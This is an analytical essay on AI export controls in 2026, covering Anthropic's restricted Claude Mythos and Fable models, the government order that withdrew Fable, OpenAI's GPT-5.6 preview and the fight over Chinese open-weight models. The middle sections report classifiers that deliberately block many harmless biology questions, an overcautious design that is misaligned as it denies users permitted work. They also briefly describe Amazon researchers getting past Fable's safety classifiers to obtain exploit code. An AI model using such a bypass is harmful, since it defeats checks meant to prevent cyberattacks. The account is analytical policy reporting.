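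Amodei says export controls are not "a way to duck the competition", and his security argument doesn't depend on open weights. He says the most dangerous Chinese model might be one a lab trains in secret and gives only to the army. He also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, although a ban would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly than export controls.

The commercial benefit could still be large. In the example of the $3 billion model, suppose controls halve the open-weight rival's computing power and so extend the lab's lead from four months to ten. The lab would then make a $2.2 billion profit instead of a $200 million loss. It would earn this much only if no other American lab caught up first, as Google did with OpenAI's GPT-5, so controls are worth less to any one company than the formula implies.

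American labs may also benefit because chips that Chinese labs can't use become available to other customers. Colette Kress, who took over from Huang as Nvidia's interim chief executive, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would keep the lost Chinese business from hurting overall revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the customers waiting for computing power.

Anthropic's position on export controls mainly hurts its relations with Nvidia, whose chips it needs. Anthropic is partly protected because it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, and because Nvidia would take a serious risk by favouring one large customer over another while regulators are watching. Anthropic has also given up its say in ITI on every other subject the association deals with.

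The longer-term drawback is that controls encourage China to make its own chips. James reports that domestic suppliers had taken over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived. China was already trying to become self-sufficient, and its rejection of the H200 suggests that it would have continued even if the controls had been lifted. But Chinese labs that can't rely on Nvidia have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei while its chips are still worse than Nvidia's, and their orders help Huawei pay to develop better ones.

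Amodei also wants to restrict chipmaking equipment so that Huawei can't produce chips in large enough numbers. The MATCH Act is meant to do this, but it depends on the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan. The value of the controls also depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. If they come in 2026 or 2027, as he predicted, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to matter. If they take another decade, the controls will have added a few months of lead but also created a competitor to Nvidia that no American rule can restrict.

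## Restricting access to Claude Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, and Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks. By then, Anthropic had spent two months limiting who could use its strongest model and had given up sales to do so.

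### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. For example, Fable will tidy up a web server's code, but a request to attack the server goes to Opus 4.8, which may refuse. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Mythos 5, so an approved security team can use it to write the attack and then fix the flaw.

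Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but they sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so Fable was much less useful to biologists than to programmers. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

Anthropic has kept this division in later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. It reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research, so a customer who has only Fable loses little outside the blocked subjects.

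### Who received Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers' models to become as capable before long, and wanted defenders to find the flaws first.

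Eleven other organisations joined the project at launch, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 groups that maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times Fable 5's launch price.

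In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Participants had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by the time Fable launched, according to TechSpot. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access instead of waiting for an invitation.

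### The White House's early requests

The Trump administration wanted Mythos for itself but was wary of letting many others have it. On 17 April Amodei met officials at the White House while the government was seeking wider access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Twelve days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The White House was concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

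The White House had no specific legal power to enforce this request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. The article also quoted Dean Ball's description of "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In June, Anthropic invited about twice as many organisations as it had under the plan the White House opposed, so the objection seems to have delayed the expansion but not prevented it.

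On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that companies could use the scheme to give the government up to 30 days of early access to a powerful new model. The order ruled out compulsory licensing.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

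On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

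The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that users gained a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only minor problems.

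Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did not keep this ability from anyone. But the company chose and ran the tests itself, and a government might reasonably worry that a method that works on a minor flaw could be extended to a serious one.

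### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one named company immediately, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two powers. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a poor fit for this order, which applied equally to civilians in Canada.

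It is also doubtful that a person who sends Claude a question and reads the answer has received an export. Under existing rules, a company exports technology when it releases something such as source code to a foreigner, but a Fable user never sees the model's code or weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

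Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the Commerce Department might argue that giving a customer access to a model amounts to releasing it, because the customer can distil it. Anthropic's public complaints about distillation by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI may therefore have supplied an argument for restricting its own sales. The argument would probably fail, according to the essay, because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

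Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. He thought dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, because they contain information someone needs to carry out an attack. That theory would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's classifiers couldn't be trusted to block such answers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

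### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. This included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable even harder to use for defending software. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, staff to help with testing, and a large allocation of computing power. Most of this fits the voluntary scheme in the June executive order, but Anthropic negotiated while its best product was off the market, so it wasn't in a strong position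 to refuse.

### The request about GPT-5.6

While Fable was unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level that its own safety policy defines for hacking. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

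OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Bloomberg reported that there were 20 partners (via The Stack) and that the government was approving access customer by customer (via The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

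He was probably right. CAISI tested the model, and Quartz (2026) reported that the public got it on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied having approved the launch and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This is legally correct. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused one and received an order, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional.

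The preview also held back Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI later used Luna to compete with DeepSeek on price. A restriction meant to address Sol's hacking ability therefore delayed a product that open-weight models could replace more easily than Sol.

### What a lab gains by holding a model back

Restricting access improves safety by giving defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. For Mythos Preview, that time was months. According to Anthropic, comparable open-weight models had arrived by late September, and in November K3.1 Pro roughly matched even Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, while Anthropic was still vetting everyone who wanted to use Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also a large jump in hacking ability in April, and OpenAI sold it to the public.

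A lab may also hope that restricting a model will slow companies that want to copy it. The June shutdown happened to cut off their access to Fable's answers, and Fable 5 was on sale for only about 19 of the 37 days between its launch and Kimi K3's. This makes the White House's allegation that Fable's answers account for much of K3 even less likely to be true. But open-weight developers still caught up at about their usual speed, and there is no visible sign that Anthropic's restrictions lengthened its lead. K3.1 Pro came out just under five months after Mythos 5, within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated for hacking ability in general.

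A lab that keeps its best model to itself can still use it for research. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and the model spent more than a week on genomics research with little human direction. But a lab can also use a model internally while selling it, so withholding the model helps the lab's research only if doing so frees computing power or keeps the model from competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all build their own models, received Mythos Preview in April, though for security work.

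Computing power may have mattered more. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to remove it from subscriptions after two weeks because it wasn't sure it would have enough capacity. This suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April even if the model had been harmless. It is still consistent with what Anthropic said in the spring, since 120 organisations need far less computing power than the general public.

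### What it costs

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it began selling Fable 5. In the example of the $3 billion model, two months of restricted sales would cost the lab $800 million. The lab would recover this only if restricting the model also delayed its rivals by two months. The evidence so far suggests that the restriction delayed them by nowhere near that long.

Restrictions also threaten the investments that labs have made expecting a worldwide market. In the essay that Willison excerpted, Ball wrote that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

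Anthropic evidently could afford the cost. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, which included the whole period when Mythos Preview was its best model and most of the days when Fable was switched off. Its older models were selling well enough. An ordinary Fable launch in April might have brought in even more revenue. A lab with slower growth or less cash would find it much harder to go two months without its flagship.

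### Safety reasons and commercial effects

Anthropic said it limited access to Mythos because of the danger of cyberattacks, and there is good evidence that the danger was real. The developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux have patched the flaws Anthropic described, and AISI also found an unusually large jump in hacking ability.

The policy also had commercial effects. It put Anthropic's best model to work inside some of the world's largest companies, which are valuable customers, with Anthropic covering part of the cost. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. Fable's distillation classifier protects Anthropic's lead, although Anthropic justifies it on safety grounds, arguing that someone could release a copied model without safeguards.

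A company can benefit from a policy it adopted for other reasons, and several of Anthropic's choices make poor commercial sense. Sending nearly all biology questions to a weaker model drives away drug companies. Anthropic said that keeping business customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs". Pricing Mythos 5 at less than half of what Mythos Preview cost also makes little sense if Anthropic wanted to use scarcity to keep prices high. Safety explains more of what Anthropic did than commercial motives do, though the distillation classifier fits both explanations equally well.

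### Did Anthropic's warnings bring on the order?

Some critics blamed Anthropic for its own troubles, arguing that it had warned so often about dangerous AI, and about Mythos in particular, that the government believed it. To test part of this claim, the Financial Times counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026. These made up about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to the analysis, which Ars Technica carried in *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

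The count shows that Anthropic talks about these subjects about eight times as much as OpenAI does, but not that the talking caused the order. Anthropic also had the model with the strongest hacking ability, which would explain both the warnings and the government's concern. Government action may also have prompted some of the talk, since a company in a dispute over restrictions is bound to write about them. With only two companies to compare, any other difference between them would explain the outcome just as well.

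One such difference is their relationship with the government. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models without conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right. The government was also responding to a specific report from Amazon. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's public statements had been much quieter.

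The warnings could still have contributed. Officials used Mythos as a measure of danger when they called GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like", and they had learned from Anthropic what Mythos could do. But a lab that finds thousands of serious software flaws has to tell the people responsible for the software, and it could hardly have kept its findings secret from the government.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no lab could release anything, since no developer knows how to prevent every such bypass. It did not object to the government having the power to block a model. Amodei had proposed such a power in an essay days before the order, with outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic complained that the order had followed no transparent process of that kind.

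In late July Anthropic was the only major American lab that had not signed a letter defending open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused it of inconsistency, because it had made much the same case for itself in June. The parallel is only partial, because Anthropic had objected to weak evidence and a bad process, and one can object to those and still believe that some models should never be available for download.

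### Reliability as a reason to choose open weights

Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded to its own machines. Before June this advantage was mostly theoretical, since closed labs usually give some notice before retiring models. In the shutdown, customers of a leading American lab lost access to the model less than five hours after the letter, and those affected included Americans as well as the foreigners named in the order.

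Graylin and Rosenwasser list several examples of how quickly sellers of alternatives responded. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any company could run, regardless of borders. The day after that, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of "the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers worldwide to use open weights to control their own fate.

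Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the three model announcements as responses to the order. The order may have prompted the advertising, but it was unexpected, and Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight. Any model released within a day or two of the order was almost certainly coming anyway. The announcements are also poor evidence of how customers responded, because they mostly show what sellers said.

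Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the most popular models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before the shutdown, and low prices and better models explain much of it. The article has no figures that separate the effect of the order from these other causes.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter, so there is no sign that customers left in large numbers. This is weak evidence, because Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and few companies could have come to depend on it. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or try GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with the older GPT-5.4, so anyone who switched to it for reliability probably had to accept a weaker model.

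The effect may be slower and appear in how companies plan. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses that closed models can disappear "at a moment's notice", and that they might need open models they can own or should avoid the newest models. A company can follow this advice and still use Claude by keeping a tested open-weight model as a backup. Anthropic would lose little revenue at first, but a customer that has already set up and tested an alternative can leave much more easily when Anthropic next raises a price or tightens a limit.

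Foreign governments and companies have the strongest reason to prepare, because the order targeted them. Many would still need a cloud company to run a model as large as K3, and a government can pressure that company too. But they would be safer than with Claude, because they could move the same weights to another host.

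## The push to restrict Chinese models after Kimi K3

The June shutdown of Fable gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government could switch off. But within days of Moonshot AI launching Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Trump administration officials were discussing restrictions on some of those models too, including measures that the administration had rejected a year earlier. Critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese models, which would have removed some of the closed labs' cheapest competitors from the American market.

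### OpenAI's proposals on DeepSeek

OpenAI had asked the US government for limits on Chinese models in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1. In OpenAI's proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, Vice President for Global Affairs Lehane (2025) described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He compared building on its models in critical infrastructure to relying on Huawei's equipment, saying that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate a model. He also warned that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over users' data.

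SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. Lehane's wording was narrower. He listed security conditions that the United States could set for data centres in "Tier I" countries, mainly allies, in return for easy access to American chips. One condition was a ban on Chinese equipment and on models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He didn't say whether this covered every Chinese model. He also wrote in the proposals that the world needs both open and closed models.

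Such a condition is much narrower than a ban on American companies downloading R1, but it would have benefited OpenAI financially, because many foreign customers would look for a host in those data centres. The privacy argument is also weaker for open weights than for DeepSeek's app, because a company that runs R1 on its own servers sends no data to DeepSeek.

That month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood sought a more limited rule. They urged the governors of 47 states to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *March 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025).

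### Four restrictions that officials dropped

The administration considered going much further in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published a few days after K3's launch.

| Proposal | How it would have worked |
|---|---|
| Entity List | The Commerce Department would have added several Chinese AI labs to the list |
| Security advisory | The NSA and the White House's cyber office would have warned of threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models |
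| Liability order | American companies could have hosted a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

The liability order would probably have come closest to a ban. No cloud company can guarantee that a model is secure, so most would have stopped offering Chinese models.

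Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four proposals. Some, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 came out. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios's questions, but a second report makes the Entity List proposal easier to believe. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, and that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Concern about that friction may therefore have protected Chinese labs as much as enthusiasm for open models did.

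### Kimi K3's launch

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI. It accepts text, images and video, up to a million tokens at once. Lambert noted that it came second on an index from the testing firm Vals AI and third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Moonshot AI acknowledged that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

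K3's price was high for a Chinese model. R1 had cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for o1. K3, at $3 for input and $15 for output, cost only roughly 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which it outranked in a general comparison, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares the R1 and K3 launches, concludes that Moonshot AI did not price K3 as a "discount substitute".

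Investors and journalists nonetheless treated the launch as a shock. Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day and Nvidia's more than 2%, and one outlet ran a headline saying that China had erased America's lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this reaction overblown. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models, and pointed out that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. So Washington was reacting to a model about as good as the trend predicted.

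Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that demand exceeded Moonshot AI's computing capacity and that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. On 27 July it published the weights as promised. It also released some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Other companies could then serve the customers Moonshot AI had turned away.

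### Dean Ball's post and the accusations

The day after the launch, the investor David Sacks called K3's results "concerning". He had given up the title of White House AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. He blamed American regulation, including the push for agencies to approve models before release, and complained of "companies seeking regulatory capture".

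Dean Ball responded to K3 with a long post on X, which Mowshowitz reproduced. Ball had worked on AI policy in the White House and had recently become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He praised K3 and doubted that distillation could explain its performance. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in larger models. He thought a world dominated by open-weight models would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

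Ball's comments on regulation caused most of the trouble. He guessed that the administration would eventually see that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese models. Agencies could issue warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible back doors, and regulated companies would stop using the models even without a ban. He wrote that the warnings needn't be well justified, but that they should not scare the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models, because startups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

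On 19 July, Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". He also called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" unacceptable, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026). Ball replied that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had already stopped their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, countered that Congress had passed a law restricting only some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company.

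Ball later said that he had been describing what he expected governments to do, and that he didn't like it either. He stood by his past support for open models. He thought frontier models were approaching the point where publishing their weights would be too dangerous, but had not reached it.

His explanation is believable, since he had argued in 2024 for American leadership in open models. But people could reasonably read the original post as advice rather than just a prediction, because it described an easy way to discourage the use of Chinese models and called one version of it a "happy middle ground". The post is still poor evidence of OpenAI's policy. Boaz Barak, another OpenAI employee, said that the company doesn't tell its staff what to write and that they often disagree.

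One of Axios' unnamed sources made a more serious allegation: that leading labs "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. If this is true, someone lobbied persistently for a ban while the labs publicly praised openness. But Axios did not name a lab, and an ally could be an investor or a think tank acting alone. The source also criticised the proposed restrictions, so they may have belonged to the side that fought them.

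| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI proposed a ban on some Chinese models in certain data centres | Its own submission of March 2025 |
| An OpenAI strategist described how to discourage the use of Chinese models | Ball's public post |
| Officials considered and dropped four restrictions in 2025 | Unnamed sources, via Axios |
| Labs or their allies repeatedly proposed bans | One unnamed source, via Axios |
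| Closed labs wanted the government to eliminate open competitors | Sacks's accusation, which Anthropic's chief executive denied for his company |

The documents show that OpenAI had favoured some limits on Chinese models, but not that either OpenAI or Anthropic asked for a general ban on open weights.

### The open letter

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand, according to Stout (2026) in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. That same day, mtslive reported in *7/22* that nearly 200 companies using Chinese models had already signed a letter asking the government not to block access to the models.

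Larger companies published their own letter two days later, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted it in his first post on X. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026) argues that open weights make AI affordable, increase competition and let customers control their own data. The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model and develop safeguards for it. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws.

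The letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still support keeping Chinese models out of government or power stations.

| Date in 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir |
| 25–26 July | OpenAI and Google joined |
| August | About 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX |

The August count comes from the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was still missing.

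OpenAI and Google at first declined to sign the letter but changed their minds over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Their reasons have to be inferred. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just experienced this with GPT-5.6. On 23 July, before the letter came out, its co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not directly oppose a ban.

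Signing also required little of the two companies, since both already published small open models and the letter did not call for anyone to publish a flagship. Google could earn money by renting out computers to run open models. For OpenAI, signing was also an easy way to respond to a week of anger over Ball's post. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that, before the letter, a spokesperson had said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness".

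The other signatories had commercial motives too, as Forlini points out. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit, which sells coding tools built on other companies' models, wanted Chinese competition to put pressure on prices. Because the signatories stood to benefit from open weights, the long list of signatures is weak evidence for the letter's claims about safety.

### Amodei's statement

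Amodei answered on 27 July, the day Moonshot AI published K3's weights. In a post for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent that. He also feared that criminals or terrorists would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and thought open weights might make this more likely because their developer can't monitor or withdraw them. But the ban wouldn't stop these people either, since they are unlikely to be running legitimate American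 businesses.

Amodei also proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deterring industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. Such testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree to it on biological weapons. Critics dispute whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban on the strongest open models.

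He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, customers' control and, for some uses, competition. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted tests to settle the question.

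The letter is weak on this point because most of its security argument is about software. A company can fix a program within days of learning about a flaw, and a model can help, whereas a vaccine has to be made and delivered to people. But Amodei didn't show that open models were close to giving that kind of help.

His statement fits what others at the company had written. A week earlier, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, had predicted in *Import AI 465* that publishing K3's weights would produce a boom in entrepreneurship but also spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI".

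Anthropic's refusal to sign brought it bad publicity. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described the company as the industry's most isolated leader. A company that cared only about its reputation with developers would have signed, as Anthropic's two main rivals did. But a company that sells only closed models would also be expected to refuse, so the refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic acted from conviction or commercial interest.

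### What Washington did

In August, the administration completed its framework for reviewing powerful models. It did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before launch.

This helped open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, so if closed labs had been trying to use the framework against open models, they failed. A closed American lab that took part could face a wait before selling a new model, while Moonshot AI had not submitted K3 for review and had no obvious reason to submit its next model. Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

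The framework did not rule out using other powers against Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who follows AI policy, described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing.

The government then acted mainly against copying and the supply of chips. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their warning about distillation, which resembled the advisory that officials had dropped in 2025 but was mainly meant to help labs defend themselves. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule for protecting "America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

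Neither step prevented an American company from running K3, and in mid-November the accused developers were still not on the Entity List. By then Moonshot AI had published the weights of K3's successor. The results, stricter chip controls and pressure over distillation but no mandatory testing, are closer to Amodei's list than to a ban.

### China's limits on its own models

Chinese officials had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, Reuters reported in the month of K3's launch. Yet Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in the week of the launch.

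On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the prohibited technologies included those for generating malicious code, and the restricted ones included tools for finding software flaws.

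*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) explains how the proposal treats different ways of supplying a model.

| How a foreign customer gets the technology | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| By running a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered |
| From a new open-source release | Covered if restricted, with simpler licensing |
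| From weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |

In June, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Fable over the internet as an export. China proposed the opposite rule, under which a company could sell a model's answers abroad freely but might need permission to hand over the model itself.

Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, before the rules were final. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The early evidence suggests that Beijing wanted to know about releases and be able to stop them, but was not yet stopping them.

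The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology may also help explain why Moonshot AI weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing it, though the company might have done so anyway.

The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. The controls would also give Beijing something to bargain with. If Beijing applied them strictly, closed American labs would gain more than they would from an American ban. Chinese developers would have to serve foreign customers from their own limited supply of chips, and independent hosts worldwide would have no new Chinese models to undercut one another with. Models already public would stay in circulation.

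### Enforcing an American ban

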